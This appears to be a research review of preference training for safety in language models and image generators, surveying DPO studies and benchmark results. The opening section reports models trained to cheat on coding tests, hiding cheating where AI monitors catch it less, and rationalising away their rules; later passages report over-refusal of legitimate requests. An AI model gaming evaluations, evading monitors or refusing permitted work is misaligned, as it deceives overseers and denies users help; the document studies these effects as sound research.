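Many developers now train a model to follow a written constitution, hoping that good character will survive later training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers whenever the request was written as a maths problem. This method rewards single responses rather than preference pairs, but the model still learns from its own samples.

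| Share of harmful answers to maths-style requests | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | about the same as the constitution-trained models |
| Constitution-trained models | 60% | about the same as the original model |
| Constitution-trained models, with some rewards for following the constitution | not stated | 65% |

The original model had started at 8%, and the constitution-trained models lower. Character training slowed the change but did not prevent it. A version whose constitution lacked the rule against harm resisted the change about as well, so that rule did not cause the delay. Reminding the trained models of their constitution did not restore their refusals.

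The constitution affected how the models explained their answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models first reasoned that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, a constitution-trained model reasoned that the rules did not apply because a shiv was "just a small weapon".

A second experiment used coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one held-out test rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat too. Adding rewards for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. On another coding test, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where it was harder to detect.

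Some of the character training did survive. On simple text tasks unlike the coding environments, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original. Khursheed and colleagues studied only one model and deliberately made the conditions artificial, with every coding task open to cheating. A slightly biased judge would apply far less pressure, but the result shows that a model's earlier good behaviour does not reliably protect against a labeller that rewards bad behaviour.

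## Experiments on safety training

Safety training uses preference pairs to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Few studies have compared sources of responses for these pairs. In the most detailed comparison, models trained on responses from the worst source gave harmful answers about four times as often as models trained on responses from the best.

### Seven ways of building safety pairs

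Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on each model with 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference pairs in seven ways for 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and ran DPO on each set.

They tested the resulting models on 100 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. A typical prompt asks for a script that exploits weaknesses in software. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with our averages in the last column.

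| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| The dataset's human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Best and worst from a pool of the six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
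| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| A larger open model's over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| The dataset's chosen response over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate on all six models. The pools of several models and the human-labelled pairs came next. The three methods that always preferred an outside response to the model's own came last, at least 29 points behind self-generated pairs on every model. On three of the models, self-generated pairs led the next best method by only 2 or 3 points, which could be chance with 100 prompts. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

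The ranking also depends on how harmful answers are counted. A cruder measure counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Pairs from the pool of 11 models did best on that measure, with an average attack success rate of 36%, compared with 54% for self-generated pairs. GPT-4o's grades are probably more reliable, because a model can decline without using a stock phrase. For example, one self-trained model declined a request by calling it "not appropriate for this platform".

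In separate runs with general prompts, the source of the pairs hardly mattered, and average scores on five benchmarks stayed within two points of each other for every model. Those runs produced different models from the safety runs, so the experiments don't show whether the safest models kept their general abilities or also began to refuse harmless requests.

### When two writers are easy to tell apart

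Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to reward hacking. When GPT-4o writes every chosen response and the model writes every rejected one, the model can lower its loss by favouring GPT-4o's style, without learning which content is unsafe. Consistent with this, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps on these pairs but fell slowly on self-generated pairs.

A small change in style would be enough. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, and training makes each one 28% more likely while leaving the rejected response unchanged. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in these experiments, the gap in implicit reward is

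$$0.1\times200\times\ln 1.28\approx4.9$$

A gap that large leaves the pair with almost no further effect on the policy, even if the policy has learned nothing about harm.

The researchers measured how easily chosen responses could be told apart from rejected ones by training a linear classifier, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, their scores clustered near 1 and those of the rejected responses near 0, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more when both responses came from the model being trained.

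They then plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for all the models and datasets. The safest models were trained on data of intermediate difficulty for the classifier. Wang and colleagues suggest that style reveals the answer in very easy pairs, while the responses in very hard pairs differ too little in safety for a model to learn from them.

This test shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the policies used it. Easy separation also does not mean that the difference is superficial, because a classifier would easily separate even a perfect safety dataset, in which every pair contrasts a clear refusal with dangerous instructions.

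Attempts to identify the shortcut failed. In one setting, which paired the dataset's chosen responses with the model's own rejected ones, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after the researchers matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. A more direct test would be to rewrite GPT-4o's responses in the model's own style while keeping their content.

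When one model writes both responses, training can also reach near-perfect accuracy on the pairs without changing the model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model that readily complied with harmful requests. The researchers paired its own refusals with its own harmful answers and trained it on them with DPO. By the end, it ranked almost every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

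Training on pairs of the model's own outputs did not make it safe, possibly because refusals were too rare to begin with. The refusals' average implicit reward rose to 0.85, which at $\beta=0.1$ makes a refusal about $e^{8.5}$, or 4,900, times as likely as before. A refusal that began at one in a billion would still appear only once in about 200,000 responses. Pairs from outside sources did not make the model safe either, but supervised training on refusals mixed with helpful answers did. The final model refused 97% of 218 harmful requests, but it also refused 9% of 184 legitimate ones.

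### Who picked the responses

The seven methods in *More is Less* differ in where the responses came from and how they were selected. For the self-generated pairs and the two pools, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses. The three worst methods always treated the outside response as better, so they marked the model's own response as rejected even when it was a refusal.

Comparing only the methods that used a reward model gives a fairer estimate of the effect of authorship. The difference is then much smaller, with averages of 14.3% for the model's own responses and 22.2% and 28.3% for the pools. Wang and colleagues also describe versions in which a reward model chose between the strong model's response and the model's own, but their results tables don't include them.

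The worst method uses the same chosen responses as the human-labelled pairs but replaces the rejected responses with the model's own. This replacement raised the average attack success rate from 25.7% to 56.5%. Outside responses are therefore not enough to explain the failure, because the human-labelled pairs consist entirely of outside responses and did far better.

### What off-policy safety labels compare

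An audit of two popular datasets suggests a simpler explanation for that difference. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response in PKU-SafeRLHF and in the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF as safe or unsafe. They kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | Combined |
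|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 | 92,840 |
| Chosen response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% | not stated |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% | not stated |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) | 10,931 (11.8%) |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two responses, but the percentages imply that both are unsafe in at least 80% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, both responses are safe in at least 80% of pairs, and the label often reflects helpfulness. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for a senator's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?", and the rejected one is a refusal.

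A model can still learn something from a pair whose chosen response is harmful, as long as the rejected one is worse, so Kumar and colleagues go too far when they describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as effectively inverted. It is a mistake, though, to take the chosen response out of its pair and treat it as safe, as may have happened with the worst method in *More is Less*.

We can use Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum to estimate how much this could matter. We assume that a model gives safe answers 60% of the time and that the audit's percentages apply to the pairs. We treat "safe" and "unsafe" as the only two responses and set $\beta=1$.

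| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 60% | 40% |
| Dataset's chosen responses | 17.8% | 82.2% |
| Dataset's rejected responses | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| Model after training on the dataset's pairs | 94% | 6% |
| Model after training on the dataset's chosen responses over its own | 18% | 82% |

The original pairs make the model safer because safe answers are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Replacing the rejected responses with the model's own reverses that imbalance, since the model was already safer than the source of the chosen responses. This explanation involves no stylistic shortcut, but it needs testing because the audit and *More is Less* may have used different parts of the dataset. It also doesn't apply to GPT-4o's responses, which were presumably much safer.

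Off-policy pairs can work well after filtering. Kumar and colleagues trained three models whose safety guardrails other developers had removed. Standard DPO on the filtered pairs cut the share of harmful answers on AdvBench from 94% to 16% for Llama 3, from 94% to 46% for Qwen3 and from 73% to 2% for Yi-1.5. Their own method, which presents the pairs from easy to hard and updates the reference model in stages, did better, with rates of 8%, 10% and 0.3% respectively. They did not test self-generated pairs, so these results can't show which source is better.

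A larger set of lower-quality pairs produced a less safe model. After standard DPO on 45,175 pairs from another collection, BeaverTails, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 72% of requests across three benchmarks, compared with 22% after training on the filtered set, which was a quarter of the size. The BeaverTails pairs covered different prompts, so label quality may not be the only reason for the difference.

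### When a model's own pairs make it less safe

Self-generated pairs can also lack a contrast between safe and unsafe responses, especially if the model already refuses most harmful requests. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) tests this with Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B chat models. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge preferred refusals to other answers. A general reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals.

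DPO on these pairs made the models much less safe. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded compliance, and the data included no helpfulness examples that might have competed with the refusals.

The cause was a harmful form of the drop in probability that Lambert saw for chosen responses. When the chosen and rejected responses are nearly alike, lowering the probability of the rejected one tends to lower that of the chosen one too, and the lost probability has to go to other responses. In a simpler experiment from the same work, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became much more likely to answer "Yes".

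The researchers derived a score that predicts which pairs will do this. A language model computes a list of numbers, its hidden vector, at every token position. Let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected response. The score is

$$h_c\cdot h_r-\lVert h_c\rVert^2$$

A pair's score is high when the model represents its two responses similarly. On general preference data, chosen responses consistently lost more probability in groups of pairs with higher scores.

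Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two responses of the same kind. Training on human-labelled pairs from a range of outside models also avoided a drop in the refusal rate, without this filtering.

Here outside pairs did better than self-generated ones, the opposite of what *More is Less* found. Both results could hold if the contrast between the two responses in a pair matters more than which model wrote them. When a model often complies with harmful requests, the best and worst of several samples will usually differ in safety, but two samples from a model that usually refuses often won't. As training makes harmful answers rarer, a model's own samples contain less of the contrast that made them useful, and selecting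 pairs carelessly can undo earlier progress.

### Refusals in the model's own words

A developer can also prompt the model to write a refusal that it would not otherwise have given. The video company Bilibili compared such refusals with human-written ones while training a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the safety pairs, both with the model's ordinary answer as the rejected response. The chosen response was either a refusal from a human-written collection or one that the model wrote with an instruction to refuse in its system prompt.

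Li and colleagues adopted the second version, which used refusals written by the model itself. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model gave their tokens low probability on average. Training on them made the model refuse too often and lose some of its existing abilities, while the self-written refusals avoided both problems. They give no figures for these effects.

Their example suggests another possible reason. The human-written refusal to a question about making a computer virus is a stock apology that would suit almost any request. The model's own refusal explains why viruses are harmful and suggests ways to protect a computer. A person could have written that reply too, so its content may have helped as much as the fact that the model wrote it.

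The self-written refusals aren't strictly on-policy either, because the model wrote them under a special instruction and might almost never refuse the same request without it. Part of the method's value is that it provides safe responses that ordinary sampling would miss.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) investigates why stock refusals are a poor target for training. About half of Llama 3's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening among its answers to ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of them. In supervised training, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. Refusals specific to each request took longer to learn but generally held up better under later training on harmless data.

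### Prompts with no safe sample

Zhang and colleagues then applied this idea to DPO with on-policy pairs. Three chat models, Alpaca, Mistral and Vicuna, each wrote 50 responses to every prompt from PKU-SafeRLHF. One model scored the responses for helpfulness and another scored them for harmfulness. The chosen response had the best combination of safety and helpfulness, and the rejected response was the most harmful one. If none of the 50 was harmful, the rejected response was usually an unhelpful one.

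The comparison models were trained on the dataset's existing pairs. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench after DPO and after further training on harmless instructions.

| Model | Existing pairs, after DPO | On-policy pairs, after DPO | Existing pairs, after further training | On-policy pairs, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |
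| Vicuna | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |
| Alpaca | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |

On-policy pairs helped Vicuna and Alpaca at first, and all three models retained slightly more of their safety after ordinary further training. But that training badly damaged both versions, and the difference between them was small by comparison. The comparison also changed the selection method, and the existing pairs came from an Alpaca model, so for Alpaca the test is better evidence about the selection method than about which model wrote the responses.

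The procedure discards any prompt for which none of the 50 responses is safe enough. This removed 34.4% of the 10,813 prompts for Alpaca and 11.5% each for Mistral and Vicuna. If a model answers a prompt safely 5% of the time, there is an 8% chance that 50 samples contain no safe answer. If it does so 1% of the time, the chance is 61%. The filter therefore mostly removes the prompts on which the model is least safe, where a better example would help most.

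A model may still learn to refuse these requests by training on similar ones, but the training does not test whether it does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest drawing more samples or adding verified outside responses. The dataset's existing pairs may not help, since the audit found that most of their chosen responses were unsafe. Using a system prompt to ask the model for a refusal, as Li and colleagues did, could fill the gap with little extra effort.

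The procedure keeps prompts that rarely lead to a harmful answer. All 50 samples from such a prompt will usually be harmless, so most of the pairs built from these prompts contain no harmful answer.

### Harms outside these tests

Across the experiments, a low training loss was poor evidence of safety, and pairs worked best when their responses differed in safety rather than mainly in style. The results give some support to choosing safe responses that the model could plausibly have written. They don't show that the model must write both responses, because pairs from other sources worked well once cleaned.

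Nearly all the evidence comes from requests that openly ask for something harmful. A model can handle these well and still be easy to manipulate. After standard DPO on the filtered pairs, Yi-1.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of AdvBench requests. On a different set of requests, where Kumar and colleagues supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate was 34%. Zhang and colleagues also tested supplied openings and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), and found that training with on-policy pairs gave somewhat safer results than training with the existing pairs. *More is Less*, which has the widest comparison of sources, used only direct requests.

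Training also protected less well against kinds of harm that were uncommon in the data. Across the three models that Kumar and colleagues trained, the harmful response rate after standard DPO was 29.7% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, and 16.5% in the others. With their staged method, the rates were 7.5% and 4.4%. These results concern categories that are rare in the training prompts, which are different from harmful answers that the model itself rarely gives.

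AdvBench is too small and too familiar to measure such answers. The original releases of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5, which still had their guardrails, gave at most one harmful answer to its 520 prompts after standard DPO. A model could give no harmful answers in 520 independent trials and still have a true rate of about 1 in 170. With 100 trials, the true rate could be about 1 in 30. A model that failed once in 10,000 conversations would almost certainly give no harmful answers on a test of either size.

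None of these studies measures how often a model volunteers something dangerous in reply to an innocent question, or how often it gives harmful advice only after a long conversation. They also leave out harmful actions by models that use tools, and harms that the judge fails to recognize. So they don't show whether self-generated pairs can remove a harm that the model almost never produces, or whether developers would have to add constructed examples of it to the data.

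## Evidence from image generators

Fresh preference pairs seem to help image generators too, but a generator that only imitates its own best images may gain nothing or get worse. Image generators work so differently from language models that the DPO loss needs an approximation, which complicates what "on-policy" means.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of these generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a finished image $y$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

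$$y^{(t)}=\alpha_t\,y+\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 0, where the image is clean, to $T$, where it is almost entirely noise. A network receives the noisy image, the step number and the caption $x$, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Early steps determine the layout, and later ones add texture. Flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, work similarly but predict a velocity, which is the direction from the image to the noise.

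DPO needs the probability of each response. A language model can produce a given sequence of tokens in only one way, so multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the sequence. But a diffusion model can reach the same image through countless series of noisy intermediate images, and the probability of the finished image is the sum of the probabilities of all those series. As Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, nobody can compute that sum in practice.

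### From probabilities to denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO, a method from Bram Wallace and colleagues, avoids the sum by measuring how well the model removes noise from each image. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, set out the loss. It compares the errors of the reference model and the model in training:

$$a_\theta(y,t)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{(t)},x,t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y^{(t)},x,t)\rVert^2$$

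This quantity is positive when the model in training predicts the noise better than the reference model does. It takes the place of the log-ratio in ordinary DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diff-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta T\lambda_t\,(a_\theta(y_c,t)-a_\theta(y_r,t))\big)\big]$$

The average runs over the pairs, the steps and the random noise, and $\lambda_t$ sets the weight of each step. As in ordinary DPO, the loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even while the model gets worse at denoising both images.

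Computing the exact objective would require the intermediate images that the model would have produced on the way to each finished image. Diffusion-DPO approximates them by adding noise to the finished image, which takes little compute but may give intermediate images that the model would not produce. Training can therefore be off-policy at the intermediate steps even when the model made both finished images in a pair.

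Kim, Lyu and colleagues try to reduce this mismatch. In one version of their method, they train one model on the chosen images and another on the rejected ones, then use these models' predictions as targets at each step. They report better results than with Diffusion-DPO's targets. They still make noisy images by adding noise to finished ones, so the method corrects only the targets.

### Where the images in Pick-a-Pic come from

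Much of this research uses a dataset that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Pick-a-Pic*. Visitors to a web application typed a caption, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application kept replacing the rejected image with a new one until the visitor changed the caption. The first version of the dataset has more than 500,000 comparisons. The second has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 captions, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

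The dataset's images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Researchers often use them to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generated none of them, so the data are off-policy. The mismatch is only partial, because Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training SDXL on the dataset is also mostly off-policy, since many of the images came from the other generators.

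When different generators made the two images in a pair, the label partly reflects which generator people liked better. Visitors usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to Stable Diffusion 2.1. They also usually preferred images made at a guidance scale of 9 to those made at 3. Guidance exaggerates the caption's effect on each denoising step. A model could therefore lower its loss by learning the look of one generator or setting, much as a language model can learn GPT-4o's style from safety pairs.

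The dataset is also dated. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, note that its images are 512 pixels wide, while most newer generators produce images twice that width. They say that collecting the dataset cost nearly $50,000 and estimate that one of similar size with automatic labels would cost about $200.

### Fresh pairs and step-by-step pairs

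The simplest on-policy method keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss and changes only the data. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe one version in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. For each caption, the current model makes eight images, and five automatic scorers rank them. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward predict human preferences, the CLIP score measures how well the image matches the caption, and the fifth rates attractiveness. The images with the best and worst average ranks become the chosen and rejected images in the pair. The updated model then makes the next batch.

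A preference between two finished images gives little information about which denoising step went wrong. Diffusion-DPO and a related method, D3PO, apply the same preference to every step, but *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that which image is preferred can change from step to step.

Step-by-step preference optimization (SPO) compares candidates during the denoising process instead. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the procedure:

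1. From the current noisy image, the model samples several candidates for the next, slightly cleaner one.
2. A preference model that can judge noisy images picks the best and the worst, which become a pair.
3. The software chooses one candidate at random as the starting point for the next step.

SPO uses ordinary sampling for the noisiest steps. After that, the model produces every intermediate image in a pair, so the data are on-policy during denoising as well as at the end.

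Both images in an SPO pair develop from the same noisy image, so they look alike and differ mainly in detail. This may be why training SDXL with SPO improved visual quality but not caption following in Karthik and colleagues' tests. Its visual quality score rose from 0.72 to 0.82, while its score for following long captions stayed at 74.7. A version trained with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic gained less in visual quality, scoring 0.74, but more in caption following, scoring 76.7. The two versions differed in more than how their pairs were built, so the comparison only suggests this explanation.

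### Training against earlier versions of the model

Self-play methods need no judge, because the chosen image comes from a dataset of good examples and the rejected one comes from an earlier version of the model. SPIN-Diffusion, for example, generates the rejected images with the latest saved checkpoint and assumes that they are worse than the dataset's.

In *SePPO*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) question that assumption and also test which checkpoint should generate the rejected images. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for seven rounds and saved a checkpoint after every 30 updates. When the rejected images always came from the original model, performance improved at first and then fell. When they came from the latest checkpoint, training became unstable. Choosing at random among all the earlier checkpoints gave similar quality to using the latest one and made training more stable.

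Their method also allows for the model's own image being good. Each update compares how well the current model and the earlier checkpoint denoise the dataset image. If the current model does better, the loss pushes it away from the checkpoint's image, as in ordinary DPO; if the checkpoint does better, the loss pulls the model towards that image. But the comparison doesn't assess the checkpoint's image itself, so the loss could reinforce a distorted hand just because the checkpoint denoised the dataset image better.

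### Regression on the model's own images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, take a different approach that needs neither image probabilities nor explicit pairs. In their main setup, the model makes 24 images for each caption. A scorer rates them, and the software converts each score into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with the group's average at ½. It then adds noise to each image and trains the model to predict the velocity $v$ with the loss

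$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\lVert v^{+}_\theta-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v^{-}_\theta-v\rVert^2\big]$$

$$v^{+}_\theta=v_{\mathrm{old}}+\beta(v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{old}}),\qquad v^{-}_\theta=v_{\mathrm{old}}-\beta(v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{old}})$$

Here $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that made the images. For a good image, the first term pulls the trained model towards the correct velocity. For a bad image, the second term fits a mirrored prediction, which moves the trained model the other way. The two effects cancel for an image with an average score, so such an image keeps the model where it was. A failure that never appears among the samples has no effect on the loss, as in on-policy DPO.

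Zheng and colleagues compared DiffusionNFT with FlowGRPO, which makes each denoising step random so that GRPO can use the step's probability. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2.5-billion-parameter model, on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right colours and numbers. DiffusionNFT raised the score from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while FlowGRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low partly because DiffusionNFT doesn't use guidance. With guidance, the model scored 0.63 before this training.

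Zheng and colleagues found that with strictly on-policy training, which always samples from the latest model, scores rose quickly at first, but training became unstable and could collapse. When the sampling model changed very slowly, training was stable but took impractically long. They settled on a sampling model that follows the trained one closely at first and more slowly later. In language models, by contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the samples at every update worked about as well as refreshing them less often.

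Without the negative term, the scores collapsed almost immediately, whereas language models can often learn well from their own best answers alone. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts the method to generators that predict an average velocity and keeps both the positive and negative terms.

### When online training wins and when it loses

Hu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of online and offline data for images. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in two ways, using DPO or supervised learning on the chosen images alone. Each method used either fresh images from the model or the existing pairs in Pick-a-Pic. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original according to the five scorers, with our averages for the two offline runs.

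| Method | Images | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Attractiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Model's own, fresh | 40.4% | 46.6% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 59.3% | 50.9% |
| Supervised | Pick-a-Pic | 73.4% | 80.7% | 56.3% | 74.9% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| DPO | Model's own, fresh | 77.4% | 82.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% | 73.4% | 74.8% |
| DPO | Pick-a-Pic | 73.3% | 69.8% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 63.4% | 65.1% |

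Fresh images were about 10 points better for DPO but about 20 points worse for supervised training. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to image quality. To save time, they made the fresh images in only ten denoising steps, which often produces poor images. Supervised training copies the chosen image, including its flaws. DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected images, so flaws that are equally common in both largely cancel out, as Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum predicts. With SDXL, supervised training on fresh images made the model worse, with an average win rate of 43.1%.

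This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Pick-a-Pic's images also came from different generators, some newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so supervised training on them partly teaches the model to imitate better generators. Repeating the online run with more denoising steps would show how much the shortcut matters. DiffusionNFT's tests of its negative term also used ten-step images, so the same problem may have contributed to the collapse there.

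The labels also differed, because the five scorers in the table ranked the fresh images, while human visitors labelled Pick-a-Pic. This difference gave both online runs an advantage, which may account for some of online DPO's lead. The lead was only 4 points on PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic's labels, but 19 points on ImageReward. The supervised result is harder to dismiss, because the online run lost despite the advantage.

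Training settings can matter as much as the source of the images. Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the second version of Pick-a-Pic and measured win rates with the same five scorers. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO averaged 69.4%. Updating the reference model during training and giving more weight to the early denoising steps raised this to 78.8% without new images. They had to limit how far the reference model could drift, because unrestricted updates ruined the images.

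### A game between the model and its previous version

Hu and colleagues' paper is mainly about a new method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization. It treats training as a game in which the model tries to make images that beat those of its previous version. A Nash equilibrium is a policy that no other policy can beat, after a KL penalty is applied. The method doesn't require every image to have a fixed reward, so in principle it can handle cyclic preferences, such as those of the three people in Zeng and colleagues' example.

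If $w_k(y)$ is the chance that an image beats a random one from the current policy $\pi_k$, the ideal next policy is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\pi_k(y\mid x)^{1-\gamma}\,e^{w_k(y)/\eta}$$

The constant $\eta$ controls the size of each update, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the original model and the latest one. At $\gamma=1$ the training loss is the same as online DPO's, and at $\gamma=0$ the original model no longer constrains the policy. The best overall results came at $\gamma=\tfrac12$, where the average win rate was 78.5%, compared with 74.8% for online DPO. For SDXL, the average win rate rose from 74.2% to 77.7%.

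In their language-model experiments, Kim, Yun and colleagues also found that resetting the reference completely in each round eventually did harm. However, the image experiments don't test how well the new method handles cyclic preferences, because averaging the ranks gives each set of eight images a single order, with no cycles within it.

### A model's own images against other generators'

Karthik and colleagues compared sources more directly by training SDXL either on images from four generators, including SDXL itself, or on SDXL's images alone. Both datasets used automatic scores as labels. The first two measures below test how well images follow long captions.

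| Training images | Caption score (DSG) | Caption score (VQAScore) | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| SDXL's own | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |
| Four generators' | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

Training on SDXL's own images produced about four-fifths of the improvement in following captions but only about a fifth of the improvement in visual quality. Even DPO with random labels reached 0.74 for visual quality. A likely reason for the gap is that one generator's images vary in whether they include what the caption describes but have similar visual quality. Li and Khashabi's language models similarly benefited from a mixture of their own and outside responses.

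*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied offline training with both kinds of data. Its method uses the same two mirrored predictions as DiffusionNFT but applies them to a fixed dataset of pairs. The paper compared this method with FlowDPO, the flow-matching version of Diffusion-DPO, and with supervised training on the chosen images. All runs started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The results below use a guidance scale of 3, and the text score measures how accurately the model draws written words.

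| Source of pairs | Method | GenEval | Text score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| A frozen copy of the model | Supervised | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| A frozen copy of the model | FlowDPO | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| A frozen copy of the model | FlowCPO | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| Other generators | Supervised | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Other generators | FlowDPO | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
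| Other generators | FlowCPO | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Results from the two sources of images are not directly comparable. Han and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each kind of task on the model's own images, using captions like those in the test, but trained one general model on other generators' images. Only methods that used the same source can be compared fairly. FlowDPO beat supervised training on GenEval and text when the images were the model's own, but did worse than it on all three measures when they came from other generators.

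Both Hu and colleagues and Kang and colleagues also found that supervised training beat plain DPO on Pick-a-Pic, where the images come from other generators. In Kang and colleagues' tests, supervised training had an average win rate of 76.8%, against 69.4% for DPO. Supervised training copies the good images in full, which is useful when they come from a stronger generator, while DPO learns only how they differ from the rejected ones. But on the four-generator dataset, Karthik and colleagues found that DPO beat supervised training both in following captions (78.8 against 76.6) and in visual quality (0.81 against 0.78). DPO also did better on another model's pairs in the *CroCo* experiments with language models.

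How a loss uses rejected images also matters. A simplified form of FlowDPO subtracts the error on the rejected image, so a model can keep lowering the loss by getting worse and worse at denoising that image. FlowCPO instead adds two errors, neither of which can fall below zero. In runs that trained only on GenEval pairs, ImageReward was 1.03 when the loss used only the chosen images and −0.28 when it also subtracted the rejected image's error at full weight. Subtracting that error at a tenth of the weight caused no such drop. But training with FlowCPO's loss diverged when the rejected images had ten times the usual weight.

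### Gains that depend on the scorer

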